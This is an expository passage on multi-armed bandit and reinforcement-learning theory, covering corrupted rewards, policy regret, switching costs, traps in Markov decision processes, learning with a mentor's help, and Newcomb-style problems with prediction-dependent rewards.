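Suppose rewards are independent draws with a gap of Δ. By round t the worse arm's shortfall is about Δt, and the algorithm's settings then make it play that arm with probability roughly 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about ln T / Δ² plays of the worse arm and a regret of about ln T / Δ, or 92 in the example at T = 10,000. Unlike ε-greedy, the algorithm doesn't need a lower bound on the gap, because it uses the estimated shortfall instead.

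The proof that one algorithm achieves both rates is short once we have its main inequality. Let p_t be the probability of playing the worse of two arms in round t. For any table, apart from lower-order terms, the regret R satisfies

R ≤ c Σ √(p_t / t)

for some constant c. Since p_t is at most 1, the sum is at most 2√T, which gives the worst-case rate. With independent draws, R also equals Δ Σ p_t on average. Writing R as 2R − R and using the inequality for the first part and the equality for the second gives

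R ≤ Σ [2c√(p_t / t) − Δp_t].

Each term is at most c²/(Δt) for any value of p_t, so the sum is at most of order ln T / Δ. The learner can't play the worse arm often, because it would then lose more than the inequality allows.

Researchers were still extending these methods in 2026. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) combines the penalties behind Exp3 and Tsallis-INF for several learners that exchange messages over a network, and achieves both kinds of guarantee up to logarithmic factors. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies rewards that are linear in known features. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies choosing several arms at once, and points out that a bound on pseudo-regret does not imply the same bound on expected regret, whose benchmark is at least as high.

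Guarding against adversarial rewards can also slow learning when rewards are independent draws. In best-arm identification, the learner must name the best arm at the end, and the rewards along the way don't count. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2018) notes that uniformly random play has the optimal error rate for adversarial rewards, and proves that a learner with a robust guarantee can match the best rates for independent draws only on some problems. A learner that concentrates on the closest contenders learns faster from independent draws, but it neglects the other arms, whose rewards an opponent may raise later.

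### Rewards that are only partly corrupted

Many environments mix randomness with hostility. For instance, most clicks on an advertisement may be genuine while a competitor fakes a few. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris et al., 2018) models this with independently drawn rewards, some of which an opponent then alters. The total corruption C is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

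A small C is enough to make UCB1 fail. In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, suppose the opponent changes the better arm's reward to 0 every time the learner plays it. That arm's index is then only the bonus √(2 ln t / n), which falls below 0.5 after about 74 plays and stays there until round 10,000. The opponent removes about 44 units of reward, and the learner loses about 990 because it plays the worse arm in nearly every round. Over 100 million rounds, the opponent removes only about 88 units, while the learner loses almost 10 million. Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks that change rewards by a total of order ln T work against both UCB and ε-greedy, even when the attacker doesn't know the arms' averages.

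No algorithm can avoid all such damage. An opponent can hide a gap of Δ by lowering the better arm's average to match the other's. This uses Δ of corruption per round, so a total of C lasts for C/Δ rounds. During that time the learner can't tell which arm is better, so in at least one of the two cases, the example or its mirror image, it plays the worse arm at least half the time and loses at least C/2, measured by the original averages. With a gap of 0.1, a corruption of 100 units can hide the gap for 1,000 rounds and cause a loss of 50.

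Lykouris and colleagues limit the damage from corrupted rewards by running several copies of an algorithm that eliminates bad arms. The copies are chosen at random, each half as often as the one before. The opponent can't tell which copy will receive a corrupted reward, so the copies chosen less often receive little of the corruption. When one of these eliminates an arm, every copy chosen more often drops it too. The method doesn't require knowing the total corruption C, but its regret bound multiplies the usual logarithmic term by C.

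Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum, so corruption adds only about KC to a nearly logarithmic regret. Their algorithm runs in phases and plays apparently bad arms less often instead of eliminating them, so an arm that looks bad because of corruption gets another chance in the next phase.

Tsallis-INF tolerates corruption without modification. Repeating the proof above with an allowance for C adds a term of order √(C ln T / Δ) to the regret bound, and *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightens the analysis. This term can be smaller than C/2 because regret is measured here in the altered rewards. While the opponent hides the gap, both arms have the same average reward, so choosing either one adds no regret. The altered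 rewards are the right measure if the corruption changes what the learner receives, and the original rewards are right if it changes only what the learner observes. Fake clicks are an example of the second case, because they bring the advertiser no customers.

### Environments that a model describes only in part

Exp3's bound contains √K, so it is useless when there are infinitely many arms, such as all possible timings of a city's traffic lights. The usual remedy in the adversarial setting is to assume that each round's rewards depend on the arm in a regular way, for example linearly. Kosoy (2024) objects in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that real rewards may not be this regular, because drivers might suddenly change their habits once a red light exceeds a certain length.

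Kosoy instead lets a model leave some things unspecified. A hypothesis gives each arm a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, an opponent called nature can pick any distribution from the played arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner has a class of hypotheses and knows that one of them is true, but not which.

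An arm's guaranteed reward is its lowest expected reward over its credal set. The informed agent knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will pick, so it plays the arm with the highest guaranteed reward, V. Regret over T rounds is TV minus the learner's lowest expected total reward across all the choices the true hypothesis allows nature to make.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets the timing of traffic lights in a small city whose residents drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, and the split between the two destinations may vary with the weather, the films or the lights. For any timing, the worst case sends as many drivers as possible down the road with the longer wait. The informed agent chooses the timing that makes this worst case least bad. Kosoy's algorithm extends the optimism of UCB to guaranteed rewards. In this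 example its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even though there are infinitely many possible timings (arms) and drivers may react abruptly to changes in timing.

The drawback is a weaker benchmark, as Kosoy acknowledges. Suppose the second arm's average reward is always 0.5, while the first arm's may be anything from 0.45 to 0.75 in each round. The guaranteed averages are 0.45 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second, so the informed agent plays the second. If the first arm's average is actually 0.6 in every round, a learner that always plays the second arm has no regret by this definition, yet over 10,000 rounds it earns 1,000 less on average than it would have by always playing the first.

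Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the benchmark less weak than it looks. A learner with low regret under each true hypothesis must do nearly as well as the best of their guarantees. If the class also includes the hypothesis that the first arm's average is always 0.6, the learner in the example has to approach 6,000. It can therefore exploit any regularity that one of its hypotheses describes.

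With finitely many arms, Exp3 is often the better choice. Each arm's expected reward in every round is at least its guaranteed reward, so the best fixed arm earns at least TV on average, and Exp3's regret bound also holds against TV. In the example, Exp3 would also approach 6,000, without needing a hypothesis to that effect. The imprecise models are more useful when there are too many arms for Exp3, or when each round is an episode of several decisions. Appel and Kosoy report that for some episodic problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight has a lower bound that is exponential in the length of the episode. Regret against the guaranteed reward is not subject to this lower bound.

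Their bounds are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for both linear models and episodes with finitely many states and actions. They contrast these with bounds for misspecified models, in which an error of ε adds a loss proportional to T. Those bounds usually require the model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas an imprecise model can leave open whatever its designer cannot predict. The class must still contain a true hypothesis. A very vague hypothesis is more likely to be true, but the reward it guarantees may be too low to be useful.

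Appel and Kosoy's algorithms may take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give one that runs in polynomial time for linear models in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. It plays one arm for a block of rounds and keeps an estimated region of possible outcomes. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges it.

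With blocks of n rounds, only about ln n blocks can force an enlargement, and each may lose up to n. The other T/n blocks lose about √n each. Ignoring logarithms, the total loss is of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) for the best n. The final version ends a block as soon as the outcomes so far clearly conflict with the region, which reduces the rate to √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the language model GPT-6 Astra. They also proved that small changes to the set-up, such as giving the outcomes the shape of a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), make it NP-hard in general even to find the best arm under a known hypothesis.

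All these results still assume limits on how the learner's past choices affect later rewards, and a machine that wears out with use violates those assumptions. In the adversarial problem, the learner's choice of arm determines which number it sees but doesn't change any later number in the table. The sum of the first arm's column is therefore exactly what an agent that always played that arm would have earned. In Kosoy's model, nature may react to the learner, but each arm's credal set stays the same, so no choice can lower the reward that an arm guarantees later.

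## Rewards that depend on the learner's earlier choices

A machine that wears out gives smaller rewards later because of how someone uses it now. In an extreme case with two arms, playing the bad arm in round one makes every later reward from either arm 0, while starting with the other arm makes every later reward 1. Round one gives no reward, and the learner doesn't know which arm is the bad one.

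After the bad first move, both arms give a reward of 0 in every round, so the learner loses nothing by choosing one over the other. Its ordinary regret, summed along its own path, is zero. But over 10,000 rounds it receives no reward, while an agent that had acted optimally from the start receives 9,999.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to measure this difference. Let x_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the reward in round t if the learner's plays so far are a₁, …, a_t, and let A₁, A₂, … be the plays it actually makes. Ordinary regret is

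maxₐ E Σ [x_t(A₁, …, A_{t−1}, a) − x_t(A₁, …, A_t)],

and policy regret is

maxₐ Σ x_t(a, a, …, a) − E Σ x_t(A₁, …, A_t).

In ordinary regret, the informed agent's rewards still depend on the learner's earlier plays, which Arora and colleagues call a "peculiar situation" that could never arise. Policy regret instead makes those rewards depend on the informed agent's own earlier plays. The two definitions agree if rewards don't depend on earlier plays.

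A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose playing a certain arm makes every arm give zero reward in the next round. A learner that always plays this arm has almost no ordinary regret, because after the first round no other arm would have given a higher reward.

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret when rewards can depend arbitrarily on its past choices. With two arms, any learner plays one of them first with probability at least one half. If that is the bad arm, the learner's policy regret is at least about T/2, whatever it does after round one. To set this up, an opponent needs to know only which first move is more likely.

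*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and Marinov (2021), in *Competing Against Adaptive Agents by Minimizing Counterfactual Notions of Regret*, reports that neither measure bounds the other. Policy regret is therefore not just a stricter version of ordinary regret. Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 1 if it was not played in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always plays the first arm earns 1 in total. So does any agent that keeps to one arm, so the learner's policy regret is zero. Its ordinary regret is 9,999, because the other arm would have given 1 in every round from the second onwards. Ordinary regret better indicates that the learner could improve, since alternating between the arms would earn 10,000. Policy regret against single arms does not detect this because it compares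 the learner only with agents that never switch.

Rewards can depend on the learner's earlier choices without being adversarial. Marinov finds that when two players in a game respond to each other and both use natural algorithms with low ordinary regret, both also have sublinear policy regret.

### Rewards with a short memory

The bad first move does so much harm because its effect never ends. Arora and colleagues therefore consider rewards that depend only on the current play and the m plays before it. Any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret can then achieve sublinear policy regret if it changes arms less often.

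Their method divides the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. An algorithm such as Exp3 picks one arm per batch, plays it throughout, and receives the batch's average reward as if it were the reward of a single round. Only the first m rewards in a batch can depend on the previous batch's arm. The rest are the same as an agent that had always played the current arm would get, so ordinary and policy regret differ by at most m per batch.

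If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For Exp3, R(J) is of order √J, so the first term is of order √(τT). Longer batches increase this term and reduce the second. The two terms balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two arms, m = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the batches are about 10 rounds long and the bound is about 2,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss.

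The learner doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee holds only once the batches are longer than m. If the learner knows m, it can discard the first m rewards of each batch, which makes the bound grow more slowly with m.

### Switching costs

The simplest reward that depends on earlier choices is one that falls whenever the learner changes arms, as when a factory has to retool. Arora and colleagues did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate of regret in this setting. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) settled the question by proving that with K arms and a fixed penalty per switch, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

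*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the idea behind the lower bound. The first arm's reward follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random step of about 1 each round. The second arm's reward follows the same walk, shifted up or down by a small amount ε. A learner that stays with one arm sees only the walk, which looks the same whichever arm is better. The learner gets information about which arm is better only when it switches, because the reward then changes by one random step plus or minus ε.

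When rewards move in steps of size 1, a learner needs about 1/ε² switches between arms to detect that one arm is better by ε. If each switch reduces its total reward by 1, finding the better arm adds about 1/ε² to its regret, while not finding it risks adding εT over T rounds. These amounts are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, this gives a gap of 0.046 between the arms and a regret of about 464, compared with 100 at the usual √T rate without a switching penalty.

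An ordinary random walk would drift by about 100 over 10,000 rounds, far outside the range of 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* therefore uses a multi-scale walk, in which each round's value is a random step added to the value from 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds earlier. Each value is then the starting value plus at most 13 random steps, so the rewards stay in range if the steps are small.

The problem is hard because the learner sees only one arm's reward in each round. If it saw both, it could compare them without switching, and its regret would be of order √T. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) reports that the T^(2/3) rate remains when the learner sees only some of the other arms' rewards. The problem is also easier when each arm's rewards are independent draws with a fixed average. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, for example, every play gives evidence about that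 arm's average, so the learner can gather data in long runs and switch rarely.

### Arms that improve with practice

A skill or a new technology becomes more rewarding the longer someone works on it, so its rewards depend on the whole history of plays. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) takes an example from a 2016 paper by Heidari, Kearns and Roth. Over T rounds, a learner chooses between a first arm that gives a reward of i/T on its i-th play and a second that always gives 0.1. A learner that always plays the second arm has no ordinary regret, because switching to the unplayed first arm in any round would give only 1/T. With T = 10,000, its total reward is 1,000. An agent that always played the first arm would get about 5,000, so the learner's policy regret is about 4,000.

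For improving arms, the best policy is to play one arm throughout, so an informed agent restricted to one arm earns as much as an unrestricted one. The learner still can't match the informed agent, even when each arm improves by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose both arms' rewards rise by 1/T per play, but one of them stops rising after T/2 plays. The learner can't tell which one until it has played an arm for half the rounds, and by then switching earns less than staying. Over 10,000 rounds, the arm that keeps rising earns 5,000 and the other 3,750, while switching at the halfway point earns only 2,500. The learner picks the wrong arm half the time, so it loses at least 625 on average, or T/16 in general.

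Heidari, Kearns and Roth nevertheless proved that regret can be sublinear. They fix the arms first and then let T grow, so every bounded arm eventually gets close to its limit and the time spent on practice becomes negligible. The example above differs because its halfway point moves with T.

Since the loss is proportional to T in the worst case, researchers have since studied what fraction of the optimal reward a learner can secure. Ravichandran shows that with k arms, no algorithm can guarantee more than 3/√k of the optimum on average. In an example with 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, all but one of the arms stop improving after 1,000 plays, at a reward of 0.1, while the remaining arm keeps improving until its reward reaches 1. The learner can play only ten arms 1,000 times each, so it finds the good arm with a probability of at most 10%. If it doesn't find that arm, it earns less than 1,000.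 Its expected reward is therefore at most about 1,500, compared with 5,000 for the informed agent.

An algorithm that comes close to this limit picks an arm at random and plays it as long as its reward after t plays stays above mt/T, where m is an estimate of the best arm's final reward. Once the reward falls below that line, the algorithm drops the arm permanently and picks another. If m is not too high, the best arm never falls below the line, because an arm with diminishing returns makes its largest gains early.

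A bad arm can delay the learner only if its rewards are reasonably high. If the learner keeps playing it for a share s of the horizon T, it yields at least about s²/2 of the optimum. For √k bad arms to fill all T rounds, each would have to last T/√k rounds, and together they would yield about 1/(2√k) of the optimum. If they last less time, the learner tries more arms and is more likely to find the best one. The algorithm therefore guarantees a fraction of order 1/√k of the optimum when given a rough value of m, and 1/(√k log k) when it has to estimate m by exploring. Deterministic algorithms guarantee only a fraction of order 1/k.

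These results require diminishing returns. If an arm can give a reward of 0 on each of its first 5,000 plays and 1 on each play after that, it looks worthless until more than half the game is over, and no useful guarantee is possible.

### Markov decision processes and UCRL2

When past choices matter only through the situation, or state, they lead to, a Markov decision process with S states and A actions describes the problem well. The current state and the chosen action determine the average reward and the probability of moving to each next state. A bandit problem is the special case with one state. The informed agent knows these averages and probabilities and follows the policy with the highest long-run average reward, ρ*. Regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the learner's total reward, so the informed agent's rewards come from the states its own actions lead to. For this reason, Marinov calls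 policy regret the de facto measure of success in reinforcement learning, the study of learning in such processes.

Suppose a machine's two arms average 0.6 and 0.5 while it is in good order. Playing the second arm wears the machine out, and both arms then average 0.3. In the worn state, each play of the first arm has a 1 in 10 chance of restoring the machine. The best policy is to play only the first arm. One play of the second arm loses 0.1 immediately and then 0.3 per round for ten rounds on average, for an expected total of 3.1. In a bandit problem where the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the same mistake loses 0.1.

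In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) use the diameter D to measure how harmful such mistakes can be. D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this time is longest. In the machine example, wearing the machine out takes one round and restoring it takes ten on average, so D is 10.

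Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends the optimism of UCB from arms to whole processes. It works in episodes:

1. From the data so far, it builds confidence regions for every average reward and every transition probability.
2. Among all the processes that fit these regions, it finds the one with the highest achievable average reward, and the policy that achieves it.
3. It follows this policy until, for some state and action, the number of plays has doubled since the episode began. Then it starts again.

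With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T rounds is at most

34 · DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

For the machine, with δ = 0.05, this bound falls below T only after about 18 million rounds. Jaksch and colleagues also show that some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. For large enough S, A, D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some process. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) brought the upper bound closer to this lower bound in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*. They show that a version of UCRL2 has regret of order √(DΓSAT), up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

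### When there is no way back

If the worn machine never recovers, the diameter is infinite and the UCRL2 bound no longer limits the regret. A single early play of the second arm then reduces the total reward over 10,000 rounds by about 3,000. UCRL2 would probably make that play almost at once, because until it has tried the second arm, its most optimistic model is one in which that arm leads to higher rewards.

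A temporary trap can also have this effect. If the machine takes a million rounds to recover on average, the outcome over 10,000 rounds is nearly the same as if it never recovered.

A more cautious algorithm would not solve the problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, much like the opening example, in which one action gives high reward forever and the other gives low reward forever. Even a learner with a safe option can be wrong to keep to it. Suppose the second arm might either wear the machine out or lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. A learner that never plays the second arm loses 0.4 per round if the arm leads to the better state, and a learner that plays it loses 0.3 per round if it wears the machine out. Rewards from the first arm give no evidence about which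 will happen.

An infinite diameter can also mean that there is a state the learner can never enter, which is an easier case than a trap. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), one action gives a reward of 1/2 per round, and the other gives nothing but may have a small chance ε of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1. If ε is zero, trying the second action 100 times over 10,000 rounds reduces the total reward by only 50. But the learner can never be sure that ε is zero, so it has to keep trying. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, an efficient algorithm can't have logarithmic regret here, but the paper's own algorithm has regret of order √T.

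Theorists still commonly exclude traps by assumption. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the smallest possible multiple of log T for processes in which every state is reachable from every other. Its upper bound on that multiple grows like D³, so it too becomes infinite when some states cannot be reached from others.

### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

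One response is to state exactly what kind of recovery a guarantee needs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, do this for environments that may depend on the entire history. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted future reward available after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment is recoverable if

sup_π |E^(π*)[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞,

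where h_t is the history before round t, π* is the optimal policy and π is any other. An agent could then follow even the worst policy until round t, switch to the best one, and have almost as much to look forward to as if it had acted optimally all along. The opening example fails this test, because V* is 0 forever after the bad move and 1 after the good one.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on how the agent discounts future rewards. If a mistake takes ten rounds to repair and each round counts 1% less than the one before, those ten rounds carry about 10% of the total weight of all future rounds. That share stays the same however late the mistake happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues therefore let the agent look further ahead as time passes, for example over a horizon that grows like √t. The same repair then takes up about 5% of the total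 weight at round 10,000 and 0.5% at round one million.

One version of Thompson sampling draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over one horizon, and then draws again. Its regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable and is one of countably many to which the prior gives positive probability, and if the horizon grows more slowly than t.

The proof splits the learner's shortfall into two losses. The first arises because the learner's past mistakes have put it in a worse situation than the informed agent's, and recoverability makes this loss vanish. The second arises because the learner acts worse than it could in its own situation, and Thompson sampling makes this loss vanish even without recoverability. The theorem doesn't give a rate for either loss.

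### Counting only what is still possible

One could also ignore the loss from being in a worse situation and compare the learner, at each moment, with an agent that takes over from the learner's present state. Regret can then be low even when there are traps, because Thompson sampling removes the remaining loss without assuming that the learner can recover. But Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful under this measure, because every action there is equally bad and so any action the agent picks is a best one.

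Leike and colleagues also warn that their own optimality result gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore all of them, in case one contains a large reward.

The measure can also fail when there is no trap. Jaksch and colleagues consider an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward. It has zero regret along its own path, although it may never move to the states where rewards are high. The comparison is a fair measure of how well the agent acts in its current state, but it doesn't account for how the agent got there.

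### Asking for help

A learner can avoid traps without trying them if it has another source of information. Some researchers assume that the learner knows in advance which actions are catastrophic. Others give it a policy known to be safe and return the learner to the start from time to time. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor for help, much as a doctor might supervise a surgical robot and take over in difficult cases.

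*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the first version of this approach, treats each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round is small but gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. The total regret, not just the regret per round, has to go to zero as the horizon grows.

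A mentor alone is not enough. The 2024 paper proves that, in general, any learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The positive results need two further assumptions:

- **Local generalisation.** If the mentor's action in one state is safe, it is nearly as safe in a similar state. More precisely, using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two states.
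- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It suffices that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible predictor of the mentor's actions. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, suffices if the states are not too concentrated in any one region.

The algorithm in the 2025 paper predicts the mentor's action in each round. It then checks whether the mentor chose that action in an earlier query, at a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, the learner takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor chooses. It also asks in a small share of randomly chosen rounds to improve its predictions.

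A wrong prediction then does little harm, because the mentor took the same action in a state at most ε away, so the payoff is at most Lε lower than the mentor's. With n numbers describing each state, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and make about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random queries. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the learner makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions, and the total harm is

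ε · T^(1/(2n+2)) = T^(−1/(2n+2)),

which goes to zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper extends this to rewards in processes with traps. It runs the learner and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. As in the proof for Thompson sampling, regret splits into losses from worse states and losses from worse actions. The learner has a small chance of ending up in a different state, which can lose it at most all the rewards that follow, so the bound on total harm grows by a factor of about T. The resulting regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms, which is sublinear even though some mistakes are irreversible.

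The number of queries grows at the same rate. The table ignores constants.

| Numbers describing a state, n | Queries in 10,000 rounds | Queries in 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 6,600 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 9,600 | 934,000 |

When each state is described by 100 numbers, the learner still asks for help in more than nine rounds out of ten after a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest starting the learner with a set of recorded examples. The learner must also measure the distance between states perfectly. In practice this means recognising every unfamiliar situation, which remains an unsolved problem.

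Regret is also measured here against the mentor instead of the fully informed agent, so a learner that follows the mentor into a trap has no regret. Plaut and colleagues report that a method published by Kosoy in 2019 can do better than its mentor. It approaches the optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one, but it requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. Plaut and colleagues leave open how a learner could become cautious without a mentor, perhaps by learning from serious but nonfatal accidents.

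## Rewards that depend on a prediction of the learner

The rewards in the previous section depended on what the learner had already done. Rewards can also depend on a prediction of what it is about to do, for example when it plays against someone who has studied its habits or has a copy of its program. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reduce this situation to a choice between two arms, which they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The first arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the learner's program, run on the same problem, chooses the first arm, and 0 otherwise.

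A deterministic learner makes the same choice as this run of its program, so it never gets the reward of 1. It gets either 1/2 from the first arm when the second would have given 1, or 0 from the second arm when the first would have given 1/2, so it falls 1/2 short of the better arm in every round.

The best fixed arm in hindsight is a more lenient standard, but regret is still high. If the learner chooses the first arm in a fraction f of rounds, it earns f/2 per round. If the predictions had stayed the same, always choosing the first arm would have earned 1/2 per round, and always choosing the second would have earned f. The table gives totals for 10,000 rounds.

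| Share of rounds on the first arm | Learner's reward | Best fixed arm's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

No deterministic learner can have a regret below 2,500. The learner that always chooses the first arm earns as much as any deterministic learner can, but it has the same regret as a learner that earns nothing.

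The fully informed agent can't face this problem itself. If it knew the second arm's reward, it would know which arm its own program was going to choose, and would then choose the other. Measuring regret avoids this contradiction only because the informed agent's rewards depend on a prediction of the learner rather than of itself.

### A coin that the environment cannot foresee

Randomisation removes the regret if the environment's run of the program uses different coin flips from the learner's. Suppose the learner chooses the first arm with probability q. The second arm then has an expected reward of q, so at q = 1/2 both arms have an expected reward of 1/2 and the learner has no regret. This is how Exp4 can keep regret sublinear here.

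But the learner earns only 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, the same as if it always chose the first arm. With q = 3/4 it would earn the maximum, 5,625, although its regret would be 1,875.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, because an adversary would need the program, the exact state of the machine and any outside input, such as a video stream, to predict the result. They still don't want to require randomisation, because some agents might have no randomness hidden from an adversary, and a theory of rational learning shouldn't depend on such cases being rare. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said he could perhaps tolerate the assumption that agents can randomise. His main complaint was that regret measures the quality of the arms a learner draws but not of the probabilities with which it draws them.

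### Minimising regret by minimising reward

A version of Newcomb's problem in the same paper shows why this matters. Let p be the probability that the learner chooses the first arm. The environment knows p but can't foresee the draw. The first arm pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. The learner's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

It misses out on p/4 whenever it draws the first arm, which happens with probability p, so its regret is p²/4.

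| p | Expected reward per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. A learner that minimises regret chooses p = 0 and earns 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, although p = 1 would earn 7,500. The learner would make the same choice if it minimised the ratio of the better arm's reward to its own instead of the difference.

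A low regret bound therefore limits how much a learner can earn here. Exp3's regret is at most about 310 over 10,000 rounds, so p² averages at most 0.124 and the total reward can't exceed about 4,830. Over a million rounds, Exp3's average regret is lower, so the most it can earn per round falls to about 0.33. If regret were measured more like policy regret, with the prediction changing with the informed agent's behaviour, the learner with p = 0 would have a regret of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

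Regret can also be identical for learners that receive different rewards. If both arms give a reward of 1/4 + p/2, every learner has zero regret, although the reward at p = 1 is three times the reward at p = 0.

### What a causal decision theorist can reply

In the original Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. With these sums, it does so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

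A causal decision theorist can therefore defend p = 0. Whatever the environment has predicted, the second arm yields at least as much as the first. Learners with p = 1 earn more because the environment rewards them for a prediction, but they still forgo p/4 in every round. *On Functional Decision Theory* takes this view of the original problem, holding that most people who irrationally take one box leave with a million dollars and most who rationally take both leave with $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues against this view that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to how they reason, so the problem doesn't single out rational agents for punishment.

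The dispute is about what to hold fixed when calculating what another choice would have earned. Regret holds the prediction fixed, which already assumes the causal answer. The recommendation also depends on what the agent is choosing. If the agent sets p and the environment reads p afterwards, the agent's choice causes the payoffs, and causal decision theory recommends p = 1 too. If p is already settled and only the draw remains, causal decision theory favours the second arm.

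Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns among people, taking both boxes is right. But nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person couldn't tell whether they were the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Even causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. An environment that runs the learner's program seems closer to the second case, although Neal's argument concerns people and assumes that a simulated person would be conscious.

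In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist gains less money than others but does not lose any. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where the theorist does lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller predicts the buyer's choice correctly 75% of the time and has already put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy.

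The seller has filled at least one box, so the buyer must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. By causal reasoning, that box is worth at least $1.50. But the box the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average, and declining both boxes would have cost nothing. The seller still earns about a cent on average if she predicts correctly 51% of the time and puts $2.02 in a box instead of $3.

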